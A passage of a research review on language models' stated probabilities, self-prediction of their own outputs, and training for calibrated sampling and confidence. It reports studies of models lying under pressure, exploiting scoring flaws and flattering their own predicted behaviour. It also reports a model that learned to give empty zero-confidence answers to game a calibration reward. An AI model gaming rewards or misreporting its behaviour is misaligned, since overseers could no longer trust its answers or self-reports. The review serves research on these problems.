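|---|---|---|---|
| Share of known answers found in 100 responses | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| KL divergence of answer counts from the corpus | 14.4 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
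| Variety of jokes, rated by people from 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Variety of poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Variety of stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

The first two rows are averages over eight models and 40 questions with many possible short answers, such as "Name a chemical element". They are based on how often each answer appears in the lists and don't use the stated weights. Asking for a list produced more than 90% of the improvement on these questions, and also on jokes. For poems and stories, most of the improvement appeared only when models also had to state probabilities. People rated only 30 pairs of texts per method for each kind of writing, so differences of 0.3 could be noise, but the lists with probabilities also scored higher on an automated measure of variety.

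*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from adding a request for probabilities to its own prompt, which asks a model to list all the valid answers it can. On 23 questions with a fixed set of correct answers, the share of those answers found in 50 responses rose from 88.6% to 89.8% for Llama 8B but fell from 89.8% to 84.3% for GPT-4o. On 92 open-ended questions, a score that combines variety and quality fell from 10.0% to 9.2% for Llama 8B and from 11.0% to 8.7% for GPT-4o.

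With the original verbalized sampling prompt, the two models found 79.2% and 68.6% of the fixed answers. This was slightly more than with a similar prompt that did not ask for probabilities (72.0% and 68.1%), but much less than with a prompt that asked for all valid answers. The wording of the request for a list therefore mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities. Both models are fairly weak by current standards, and Zhang and colleagues found that variety increased 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones, so this replication may understate the benefit for newer models.

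How the number is defined also seems to matter little. Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions, including a percentage, a score for how typical the response is, and perplexity, which is lower for more likely text. A model that calculated these quantities would write very different numbers for them. Every version produced more varied poems than the baselines, and none was clearly best. The benefit apparently comes from asking for some kind of likelihood, whether or not the answer is accurate.

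Even so, models seem to associate small probabilities with unusual answers. When prompts required every response to have a probability below some limit, lower limits generally produced more varied poems, jokes and stories. On questions with a limited set of answers, GPT-4.1 found the most of them when the limit was about 0.1, and precision fell as the limit dropped further. This association requires only a rough ranking, and a model could rank its answers well even if its weights were far from any real frequency.

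### Choosing by weight

If the weights contain useful information, a program that picks from a list by weight should do better than one that picks at random. Zhang and colleagues' charity conversations, in which the simulated donor can give up to $2, offer a partial test. The table compares the resulting donations with those of real people in 200 conversations, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (lower is better):

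| Method | Average statistic |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.390 |
| Plain list | 0.287 |
| Five candidates, picked by stated weight | 0.246 |
| As many candidates as the model likes, picked at random | 0.198 |
| Small model trained on human conversations | 0.119 |

Picking at random did better than picking by weight in all nine models tested. The averages in the table cover only seven of these models; across all nine, they are 0.268 for picking by weight and 0.213 for picking at random. Weights that favor typical replies could cause this by bringing back some of the collapse.

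But the two methods also differ in who set the number of candidates, so the weights may not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues considered picking by weight and picking at random for both kinds of list, and chose picking by weight for lists of five because it gave the best balance of quality and variety. When they compared donations conversation by conversation, the average error was almost the same, at 0.628 for picking by weight and 0.625 for picking at random. A cleaner test would save one set of lists and pick from it both ways.

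*Hearsay or Fact?* compares weighted and unweighted readings of the same lists, but for a different task. A model reads a short description, such as that the ground is wet, and estimates the probability of a conclusion, such as that it has rained. It then gets a new fact, such as that there is a water festival nearby, and estimates again. In one version, the model gives five candidate probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. The researchers measured how far the estimate moved in the right direction.

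In 14 of 15 model setups, the candidate with the highest weight moved furthest, followed by the weighted average and then the plain average. For Gemma 31B, the weighted average moved 2.9 percentage points less than a single direct estimate did, and the plain average 7.0 points less. Unlikely candidates can pull an average back towards the middle, and they count for more in the plain average. For a hypothetical list of 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 30%, with weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the weighted average is 77% and the plain average is 64%.

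So the weights identify the candidates the model favors, and discarding the weights loses information. This doesn't show that the weights are calibrated, because the dataset records only whether each fact makes the conclusion more or less likely. It can't show how far the estimates should have moved, so the method that moves them furthest could be overreacting. The weights here also describe confidence in an estimate, not how often the model would give it.

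Asking for weights can also change the candidates, so the request can be useful even if the program then ignores the weights. In a smaller test with two OpenAI models, leaving the weights out of the prompt halved the spread of the five estimates. Something similar may have happened in the charity conversations, where picking at random from a list with probabilities did better than using a plain list.

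### Rounding, totals, list length and order

We have little direct evidence on whether models round the weights in these lists. Most stated confidences are multiples of 5, but that finding concerns single answers. Weights for a list of fifty states average 0.02, so they need finer steps, and the match with the corpus suggests that models can make such fine distinctions.

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2026) found that when a model gives several candidate answers with a confidence for each, the confidences often add up to more than 1. A total below 1, like the 0.47 for the coffee jokes, can be legitimate because the model is prompted for a random sample from a larger set. Researchers often rescale the weights, as Huang and colleagues did, so bad totals may not appear in published results.

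People's probabilities drift towards equal shares when they see a list of categories, and the fifty-state test is weak evidence that models' weights do the same. The KL divergence from equal weights was 0.44 for the corpus frequencies, 0.41 for Claude 4 Sonnet's stated weights and 0.35 for GPT-4.1's, so the stated weights were slightly more even than the corpus. The evidence is weak because averaging ten lists would also even out the weights. Comparing lists of different lengths would be a better test. Zhang and colleagues varied the length from 1 to 20, but they measured the variety and quality of the responses, not the weights.

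The order of the options had a modest effect on the airport weights. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the 300 airports 15 times, O'Hare was always among the top five, and their summary measures typically varied by about 10%. The weights also changed between repeated requests. At a temperature of 0.2, the same five airports had the highest weights in only 36 of 74 pairs of lists. Liu and colleagues found that when models have to think of the answers themselves, answers later in a list tend to be worse, but a program that picks at random from the list gives them the same chance as the first one.

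## Tests in which models predict their own answers

The weights a model gives in a list of states or jokes may describe something other than its own replies. In a more direct test, researchers ask a model how it would answer a particular prompt, then send it that prompt in a new conversation. They often use such tests to study whether models have *privileged access* to their own behavior, meaning that they can report facts about themselves that other models could not work out from the same evidence.

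### The dispute over privileged access

The dispute largely goes back to *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers told a model to suppose it had received some prompt, then asked for one property of its answer, such as the second character. A model asked for the whole answer could ignore "suppose" and just reply to the prompt. The model had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning.

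Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common property. The researchers then trained each model on examples of its own behavior, 30,000 in all, and tested it on new kinds of prompt. To see whether the examples alone explained the improvement, they trained a second model on the same examples:

| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
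|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the stronger model, but it predicted Llama's answers much less accurately than Llama predicted its own. More examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy leveled off at about 35%.

Part of the study by Binder and colleagues tests whether a model's predictions match the frequencies of its outputs. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" in 70% of its answers, so a calibrated model would predict "a" 70% of the time. The researchers drew 20 answers and 20 predictions per prompt at temperature 1. On a task with animal names, training Llama on its own behavior reduced its calibration error from 23.0 to 8.7, while a model trained on another model's behavior only reached 21.3. The training examples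 contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so the models couldn't have copied the frequencies from them.

But the researchers calculated the forecast from the spread of the model's 20 guesses, so the model never stated a probability itself. A model might guess in the right proportions without being able to state them. (GPT-4o has the opposite problem with the 70/30 target, which it can state but not sample from.) The calibration curves also combine many prompts, so they test calibration across all the prompts together, not whether the forecast matches the model's answers on each one.

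The advantage disappeared on other tasks. Trained models predicted the sentiment of a movie review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, no better than guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then identify the property it was asked about, which would only be possible for short answers. GPT-4o also predicted whether Llama would change its answer under pressure slightly better than Llama did (76.5% compared with 74.5%).

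Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised a different objection, that a model may predict its own answers best simply because no other model is as similar to it. If so, a nearly identical model should predict those answers about as well.

The researchers tested for privileged access in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ that differ in one grammatical detail, a model's direct preference is $\ln P(S_1)-\ln P(S_2)$, where $P$ is the probability it gives to the sentence. Its prompted preference comes from its answers to questions such as which sentence is better English. For every pair of models A and B, including A paired with itself, the researchers correlated A's prompted preferences with B's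 direct ones. If a model has privileged access, its prompted preferences should correlate with its own direct preferences more strongly than similarity between models alone would predict.

A model's prompted preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, and their correlation with its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result. Half of its material was nonsense text, which has no right answer that could lead the models to agree.

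The two studies could both be right. Song and colleagues did no training, and Binder and colleagues found little before training, so training may create an ability that ordinary models lack. But Song and colleagues point out that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar their models were. Song and colleagues tested knowledge of the same kind of probability that makes up output frequencies, so their test is close to what a self-report requires. However, they asked models to choose between two given strings, which is easier than stating how likely each one is.

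Someone who only wants accurate weights has little reason to care whether a model gets them from privileged access or from resembling itself, but the difference matters more to someone deciding which model to ask.

(A separate group of studies, several of which *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites, asks whether models notice when researchers alter their internal activations. A model could notice this and still not know how often it says "oak".)

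### When most models give the same answer

A model can predict its answers accurately without knowing anything about itself. In Parikh's census of 105 models, a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies in 28 of the 96 categories, including "Sahara" for deserts (99%) and "hammer" for tools (95%). The most common answer's share averaged 63% across all the categories. Someone who always guessed the most common answer would therefore be right about 63% of the time, without knowing which model was answering.

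The census also shows how much room is left for self-knowledge. Parikh gives each model a score, which is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over its answers, where $p$ is the answer's share among the replies of all the other models (with a small adjustment for answers nobody else gave). This is the logarithmic score, in bits, of a forecast that describes only the other models:

| Model | Loss of the generic forecast | Typical probability it gives the model's answers |
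|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 bits | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 bits | 30% |
| Phi-4 | 5.30 bits | 2.5% |

Even a perfect self-report would have a loss equal to the entropy of the model's own answers, so self-knowledge can reduce the generic loss by at most the difference between the two. For Opus 4.5, the most predictable of the 105 models, that difference is at most 1 bit per answer. Fable 5 averaged only 1.6 different answers in eight runs, so its entropy is probably low and a good self-report could remove most of its 1.76-bit generic loss. Phi-4's score is harder to interpret because much of it comes from varied sampling. It drops to 3.32 at temperature 0.

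The most informative prompts are therefore those on which a model's answer differs from other models' answers. When asked to name a cheese, Fable 5 said gouda in all eight runs, while most models say cheddar. If Fable 5 predicted gouda for itself and other models predicted that it would say cheddar, this would be some evidence of privileged access, but not conclusive evidence, because any question about cheese might lead Fable 5 to write "gouda". It would be better evidence if Fable 5 assigned gouda a weight that matched how often it gives that answer.

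Of the fruit answers that were not "apple", 77% were "mango", so an outsider who knew only that a model avoids "apple" could often guess its answer.

### Summarizing fifty answers

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) tested in *SelfReflect* whether a model can describe the whole range of its answers in a few sentences. For a question about France's main city, an ideal description might be "It's probably Paris, but it could be Marseille or Toulouse", provided that the model actually gives all three answers and gives Paris most often.

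To score a summary $s$, the researchers first collect 50 answers, $A_1$ to $A_{50}$, from the model. A perfect summary would be as useful as the 50 answers for predicting a further answer $B$:

$$p(B\mid s)=p(B\mid A_1,\dots,A_{50}).$$

These probabilities are hard to compute for whole answers, so the test uses predictions of single missing words. A second model, acting as judge, gets another answer with one word removed. It predicts the missing word after reading the summary, and separately after reading the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two predictions should be the same.

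In the paper's example, the question is who was Australia's first prime minister, and the judge must fill in the surname after "Edmund". The judge gives "Barton" a probability of 0.70 and "Deakin" 0.28 after reading the summary, and 0.78 and 0.18 after reading the 50 answers. The score is the Wasserstein distance between the two predictions, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. Kirchhof and colleagues average it over almost every word in 50 further answers, for 1,000 questions from each of three collections.

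On summaries of known quality, the measure ranked a good summary above one with false details in 98.77% of cases, and above an accurate but incomplete one in 93.20%. A language model asked to rate the summaries directly did well when the flaw was false details, but it ranked the complete summary above the incomplete one only 47% of the time. When people compared summaries, the measure agreed with their majority choice about as well as individual people agreed with one another (0.690 and 0.723, where 1 is perfect agreement).

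The measure is less precise about numbers. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers could calculate the true distance between the percentages in a summary and the frequencies of the model's answers. The measure's rank correlation with this distance was only 0.65 for individual questions, but averaged over the whole set, it ranked the kinds of summary in the same order as the true distance did. It can therefore show which way of writing summaries is better, but not whether a particular weight should have been 0.7 or 0.8.

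The researchers then tested 20 open-weight models, including four reasoning models. Each wrote a summary unaided, or with 10 or 20 of its own answers in the prompt. The baseline was the model's ordinary answer at temperature 0, with no alternatives. The table gives scores for four of the models, multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better):

| Model | Ordinary answer | Unaided summary | Unaided summary after written reasoning | Summary of 20 own answers |
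|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Unaided summaries usually described the model's answers no better than a single ordinary answer did, and often worse. Three small models improved by at most 2 points, but two of them gained 7 points when they were shown 20 of their own answers. The four reasoning models also failed.

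Stating a single answer is a strong baseline because Qwen2.5 72B always gives the same answer on half of the questions, and no summary can do better there. But the summaries it wrote after some reasoning mentioned several possibilities on 67% of the questions where its answers agreed, compared with 85% where they varied. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the summaries as nearly independent of the actual spread of answers. This slightly understates the connection, but the model clearly lists many answers that it would rarely give.

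Those answers can still be useful. The correct answer appeared in 74.1% of this model's reasoned summaries, compared with 71.3% of its ordinary answers. The prompt asked for all possible answers, which could reasonably mean the answers that might be true. This may explain part of the failure, because the chance that an answer is correct can differ from how often the model gives it.

All the models except the smallest improved when they saw 20 of their own answers. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries then scored 88, close to the 90 for summaries that people wrote from its answers, on the same scale. This rules out the explanation that the models failed unaided because they can't put a distribution into words. Another model or a person could summarize the same 20 answers, so the improvement isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

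### Predicting a word or a decision

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) provides more favorable evidence. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. In one, a model has to recognize which prompt led to a piece of its own text, and in another it has to guess a word from clues it wrote earlier. The other two are closer to self-reports.

In one test, the model must name, without reasoning first, a particular early word of the answer it would give to a creative writing prompt. Ten models got between 38% and 60% right. The model answers at temperature 0, so each prompt has only one right word and the task doesn't involve output frequencies.

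The other task uses ethical dilemmas with two options, A and B. The model reasons at length about a dilemma and then states a probability of choosing each option. The researchers average these probabilities over ten runs. In separate runs, they ask the model to predict, without reasoning, what probabilities it will state after reasoning. They also ask for its immediate view of the dilemma.

Naphade and colleagues use KL divergence (the divergence of the logarithmic rule) to compare the model's prediction and its immediate view with its average view after reasoning. Suppose a model gives A an average probability of 0.7 after reasoning. A prediction of 0.6 has a divergence of 0.022, while an immediate view of 0.9 has a divergence of 0.154, so the prediction is much closer to the reasoned view. They found this pattern in GPT-5.2.

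The target is an average of probabilities that the model wrote, not an output frequency. A model could write 0.7 for A in all ten runs and still choose A every time when told to pick one, as GPT-4o did with the 70/30 target. Averaging also hides variation between runs. Five runs at 0.95 and five at 0.05 have the same average as ten runs at 0.5.

General knowledge might explain GPT-5.2's success too. If reasoning tends to make models less extreme, a model could do better than its immediate view just by moving towards 50%, without knowing where its own reasoning leads.

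Across the benchmark, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them ($p=0.021$). If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the comparison uses an average of other models' results, and privileged access requires an advantage over the best of them. (The average covers all other models according to the text, but only the best-scoring ones according to a caption.) If a model predicts itself with 60% accuracy and three others manage 62%, 50% and 44%, it beats their average of 52% even though one of them did better.

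The choice of dilemmas may also have favored self-prediction. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed strongly. Suppose one model would give option A a probability of 0.9 and another would give it 0.2. If both predict the first model's answer by stating their own opinions, the first is right and the second is off by 0.7, though neither prediction requires self-knowledge. Song and colleagues tried to remove this similarity problem.

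### Self-descriptions that fit any model

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ask a model how often it would do something and, as a control, ask it the same question about capable AI agents in general. If the model knows something about itself in particular, its answers about itself should predict its behavior better than its answers about agents in general.

The study covers 12 model setups and nine evaluations of behavior, such as showing demographic bias, lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. Each evaluation has many situations. In the evaluation of giving in to pushback, each situation is a school or university subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers measure the rate for each subject, ask the model to predict it, and correlate the predictions with the measured rates. A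 correlation near 1 would mean that the model predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often.

The table gives average correlations:

| Information provided | The model's predictions about itself | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 (by Claude Sonnet 4, with the same record) |
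| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (about AI agents in general) |

Models predicted better with more information, but asking them about themselves never helped. When they saw the exact questions, the small difference between the self-directed and generic versions could have been due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted better from a model's record than the model itself did, and that difference is probably real (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19).

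An average of the other models' measured behavior did much better than any of these, with a correlation of 0.53. The average of the other models' answers about themselves reached 0.35, also higher than the 0.24 for the model's own answers, although averaging reduces noise, which gives the other models an advantage. In a fairer comparison, which matches each model's answers with one model's behavior at a time, the answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with that of other models.

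A null result means little if all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the measurable variation is specific to each model:

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the others, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, about 56% of the variation is specific to the model. The share was only about 4% for accuracy on exam subjects, where models find the same subjects hard, but about 97% for following company policies as a customer service agent. There was plenty to know in that case, and the models' self-reports still had a correlation of at most 0.08 with their behavior.

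After accounting for the other models' average behavior, predictions based on the exact questions still correlated weakly (0.12) with what the model did. This could come from self-knowledge or from features of the questions that the average misses.

The one clear effect of asking about the model itself was that, for harmful behaviors, models that saw only a description predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general. The students in the daffodil experiment flattered themselves in a similar way. Some models predicted that they would not behave harmfully in any situation. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to pushback on any subject, and a constant prediction like this counts as a correlation of zero.

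Questions about fruit shouldn't be embarrassing in this way, so these results may underestimate how well models can predict harmless answers. Stronger models than the ones in the study may also be available to the public. In this sample, frontier models' self-reports were no better than those of smaller models on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, but the interval for the difference (−0.12 to 0.17) does not rule out a modest improvement.

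### How close each test comes to stated weights

The designs differ in what the model provides and what the researchers compare it with:

| Study | What the model provides | What it should match | Outside comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | 20 guesses at a property of its answer | The property's frequency in 20 answers | A model trained on the same examples |
| Song and colleagues | A preference between two strings | The strings' probabilities | Other models, matched for similarity |
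| Kirchhof and colleagues | A written summary | 50 answers | None |
| Naphade and colleagues (dilemmas) | Two probabilities | Average probabilities stated after reasoning | An average of other models' predictions |
| Blandfort and Pawar | One rate for each situation | Measured rates | Generic questions, other models and an outside analyst |

Kirchhof and colleagues come closest to testing a list of weighted answers. The model has to think of the answers itself, and the researchers compare its summary with fresh replies to the same question. The study lacks an outside comparison, which would be needed before a successful unaided summary could count as evidence of privileged access. This matters less when the summary describes the replies badly, because it can't be evidence of privileged access anyway.

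Blandfort and Pawar have the strongest controls, but a correlation tests only whether the model can tell where its rates are higher. If the true rates in three situations are 20%, 40% and 60%, predictions of 2%, 4% and 6% have a perfect correlation with them. As stated weights they would be badly wrong. (The study also measures average errors, which is how it detects the flattering bias.)

These results also concern different kinds of behavior. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of one reply may be present in the computation that produces it, and that training could teach a model to report that property. A rate across many situations isn't present in any single computation. This might explain why Binder and colleagues succeeded in getting models to predict the second letter of their replies, while self-reports about broad habits failed.

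Models should therefore have their best chance of predicting their own answers when a prompt asks for one word, such as "Name a cheese", because the first token or two largely settle the answer. It is also easy to measure how often a model gives each answer to such a prompt, but none of these five studies compared these frequencies with weights that the models stated.

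## Training models to match what they say to what they do

Training can make a model's stated weights match its output frequencies by changing either one. If a model always names mango but gives it a weight of 0.4, training could teach it to name other fruit 60% of the time or to state a weight of 1.0 for mango.

### Why one score for a whole group teaches nothing

Arabi and colleagues used *reinforcement learning* to change the outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model that gave heads a probability of 0.678 when the prompt specified 0.005. In this method, a program scores the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. They chose a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model answers each prompt many times, here 64, and training compares each reply's score with the group's average.

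This suits mathematics, where each answer is right or wrong by itself. With coin tosses, only the frequencies can be wrong, not a single reply of "heads". Scoring the whole group by the TV between its frequencies and the target gives all 64 replies the same score. Each reply's score then equals the group average, so the model learns nothing.

The researchers tried to make this idea work by splitting 256 replies into four groups and comparing the groups' scores, but median TV on most of the training targets ended at 0.55, where it had started. All the replies in a group still share one score, so the score gives little information about which outcomes were too common.

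A group score can also favor collapse. Suppose the target gives one outcome a probability of 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 equally among 64 rare outcomes. A group of 64 draws from a perfect sampler has an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.106 from this target. A model that always gives the common outcome has a TV of 0.1, so it scores better on average.

### A reward for each draw

Let $q(x)$ be the target probability of outcome $x$ and $\pi(x)$ its output frequency. The squared distance between them,

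$$D=\sum_x\bigl(\pi(x)-q(x)\bigr)^2,$$

is the Brier divergence. Its derivative with respect to $\pi(x)$ is $2(\pi(x)-q(x))$, so training can reduce $D$ by rewarding each draw of $x$ with the negative of this, $2(q(x)-\pi(x))$. Nobody knows $\pi(x)$ exactly during training, but the other draws in the group provide an estimate. If draw $i$ gave outcome $x_i$, and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other draws with the same outcome, the reward is

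$$r_i=2\bigl(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\bigr).$$

Arabi and colleagues call this the *witness advantage*, after the "witness function" in the statistical theory they derive it from. They prove that, before GRPO subtracts the group's average, the expected update is in the direction that reduces $D$ fastest.

In their worked example, the target is 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and six draws give A three times, B once, C once and one unreadable reply. Each A gets a reward of 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2, because two of the other five draws are also A. The reward is 0.6 for B, 0.4 for C and 0 for the unreadable reply. The average reward is 0.27, so training makes B and C more likely, and A and unreadable replies less likely.

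The estimate leaves out the draw being scored because including it would slightly weaken the penalty for common outcomes and push the model to repeat itself. Subtracting the group's average has a similar side effect, which is severe in very small groups. With two draws, the frequencies cancel and the first draw's reward becomes $q(x_1)-q(x_2)$, so the model does best by always giving the most likely outcome. With 64 draws, the same effect shifts the best distribution by a total variation distance of at most 0.016.

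The size of the reward matters too, at least for rare outcomes. The researchers tried a version of the reward that indicated only whether an outcome was too common or too rare. Among 63 other draws, an outcome with a target probability of 0.001 has a frequency of either zero or at least 0.016, so this version gives the same signal for it as for an outcome ten times as likely. On targets with many rare outcomes, median TV ended at 0.60 with this version and 0.10 with the full reward. On the other targets, the two versions did about equally well.

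### Results on new distributions

The main run used 80 targets from five families of distributions and took about an hour on one graphics processor. The table gives the median excess TV (TV beyond sampling noise) and scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and following instructions (IFEval). The supervised method trains the model directly on the target probabilities with the logarithmic loss:

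| | Untrained | Witness advantage | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess TV, training targets | 0.477 | 0.101 | 0.053 |
| Excess TV, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.094 |
| Excess TV, new families | 0.589 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 58.3% | 48.2% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 52.8% | 28.1% |

(The first two rows leave out the family with many rare outcomes.) Supervised training fits familiar distributions better but badly damages the model's other abilities. Some of this damage probably comes from the recipe, which used a learning rate five times higher and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

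Training improved results on some new families but not others. Excess TV fell from 0.606 to 0.139 for the logarithmic series, whose shape resembles that of a family in the training set, but didn't fall for a problem about counting empty boxes. Even training on a single geometric distribution, with prompts in the format of the test, lowered the overall median to 0.397. That model was accurate only near the one parameter value in its training data, so a lower median doesn't prove that a model has learned to follow whatever distribution the prompt states.

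Separate training on opinion surveys and urn problems provides better evidence. Excess TV fell from 0.26 to 0.03 on new survey questions and from 0.48 to 0.15 on a book-preference task not used in training. It also fell from 0.31 to 0.11 when the prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them. This run lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 percentage points.

To see what errors remained after the main run, the researchers split TV into two parts. *Coverage* is the error from outcomes the target almost never produces and from outcomes the model never gave, and *shape* is the error in the relative frequencies of ordinary outcomes. On the four hardest Poisson targets, coverage error fell only from 0.95 to 0.57. Training raised the average draw from 10% to 51% of the correct mean. The draws were still far too spread out, so lack of variety was not the only problem. Rewarding variety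 alone made sampling worse, raising excess TV on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663.

Despite its title, *Sample What You Say* uses a reward that compares the model's outputs with the distribution in the prompt, not with weights the model wrote. When the untrained model listed five outcomes with probabilities, most lists were unusable, and the usable ones had a median total variation (TV) distance of 0.71 from the target. A model can evidently name a geometric distribution and its parameter without being able to calculate the probabilities. Drawing from such lists was as inaccurate after training as before, with an excess TV of about 0.95, so the improvement in sampling didn't carry over to the listed probabilities. Larger models write better lists, so this finding may apply only to small ones.

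### Teaching sampling by example

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, used supervised training on 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt requests one random number from a named distribution. One method, hard-target training, draws numbers from the distribution with ordinary software and trains the model to write them. The other, soft-target training, computes the correct probability of every next token. For a partly written answer $s$ and a next token $v$, this is

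$$q(v\mid s)=\frac{\text{total probability of answers that begin with } s \text{ and then } v}{\text{total probability of answers that begin with } s}.$$

If 12, 15 and 20 are equally likely and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 with probability 2/3, and the digit after a 1 should be 2 or 5 with probability 1/2 each.

Both methods use the logarithmic scoring rule, with the model's token probabilities as the forecast. The outcomes come from outside the model, so the model can't raise its score by making them more predictable and scores best by matching the target. Sampling error on new parameters and on 12 new families fell by a median factor of two to four. The two methods did about equally well, although hard-target training took ten times as many steps.

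The training also affected prompts that don't state a distribution. Baldelli and colleagues sent 102 requests, such as one for a random city, 100 times each. Soft-target training raised the share of distinct answers from 11% to 49% for Qwen3 14B and from 6% to 40% for Gemma 3 27B, but the share fell for three small models. These requests have no target distribution, so the test can't show whether the new amount of variety is right. GPT-OSS-20B gave more varied answers after training, but its score on a benchmark that rewards answers for being both different and good fell from 3.8 to 2.2. The clearest decline was in arithmetic, possibly because the models had practiced giving short answers without reasoning.

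*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* trained models on real survey answers. It measures variety by the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers agree. For exact matches, this is the sum of the squared frequencies, or 1 minus the Brier entropy. Before training, three of the four models had collision probabilities typically 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With enough examples, the ratio came close to 1 on all three surveys. On programming problems, where similar code counts as a partial collision, some models started out too varied, and training reduced their variety towards the human level.

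A model can match the target's collision probability without matching its distribution. For example, frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 have the same collision probability as 0.2 and 0.8. But the paper proves that the difference in collision probability is at most the square root of the logarithmic divergence from the target to the model, so a model that comes close to the target distribution also comes close to the target's variety.

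All these methods change output frequencies, so a self-report that was accurate before such training could be wrong afterwards.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Researchers have also trained the numbers that models write, using proper scoring rules as rewards. In these studies the number is the model's confidence that its answer is correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it, discuss its uncertainty and state a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $y=1$ for a correct answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

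$$R=y-(c-y)^2.$$

The first term rewards correct answers and the second is the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, stating confidence $c=p$ maximizes the expected reward, which is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the needed paragraphs to create real uncertainty. The comparison model received a reward only for correct answers:

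| | Reward for correctness | With Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, although an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The model's confidence in different answers to the same question also became more consistent. On familiar questions the confidences added up to about 1, as the weights in a complete list should, but on other datasets the total was often higher.

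The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues tried this on a model already trained to answer correctly, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to 0%.

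Adding the correctness reward to a logarithmic penalty doesn't fully remove this incentive. The expected reward for honest confidence becomes

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0, so it beats an honest attempt at any question the model has less than a 65% chance of getting right. In a toy task that involved guessing the next of five symbols, a model with this reward almost always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The Brier version kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. On the paragraph questions, however, the logarithmic version did not collapse and reached an accuracy of 59.5%.

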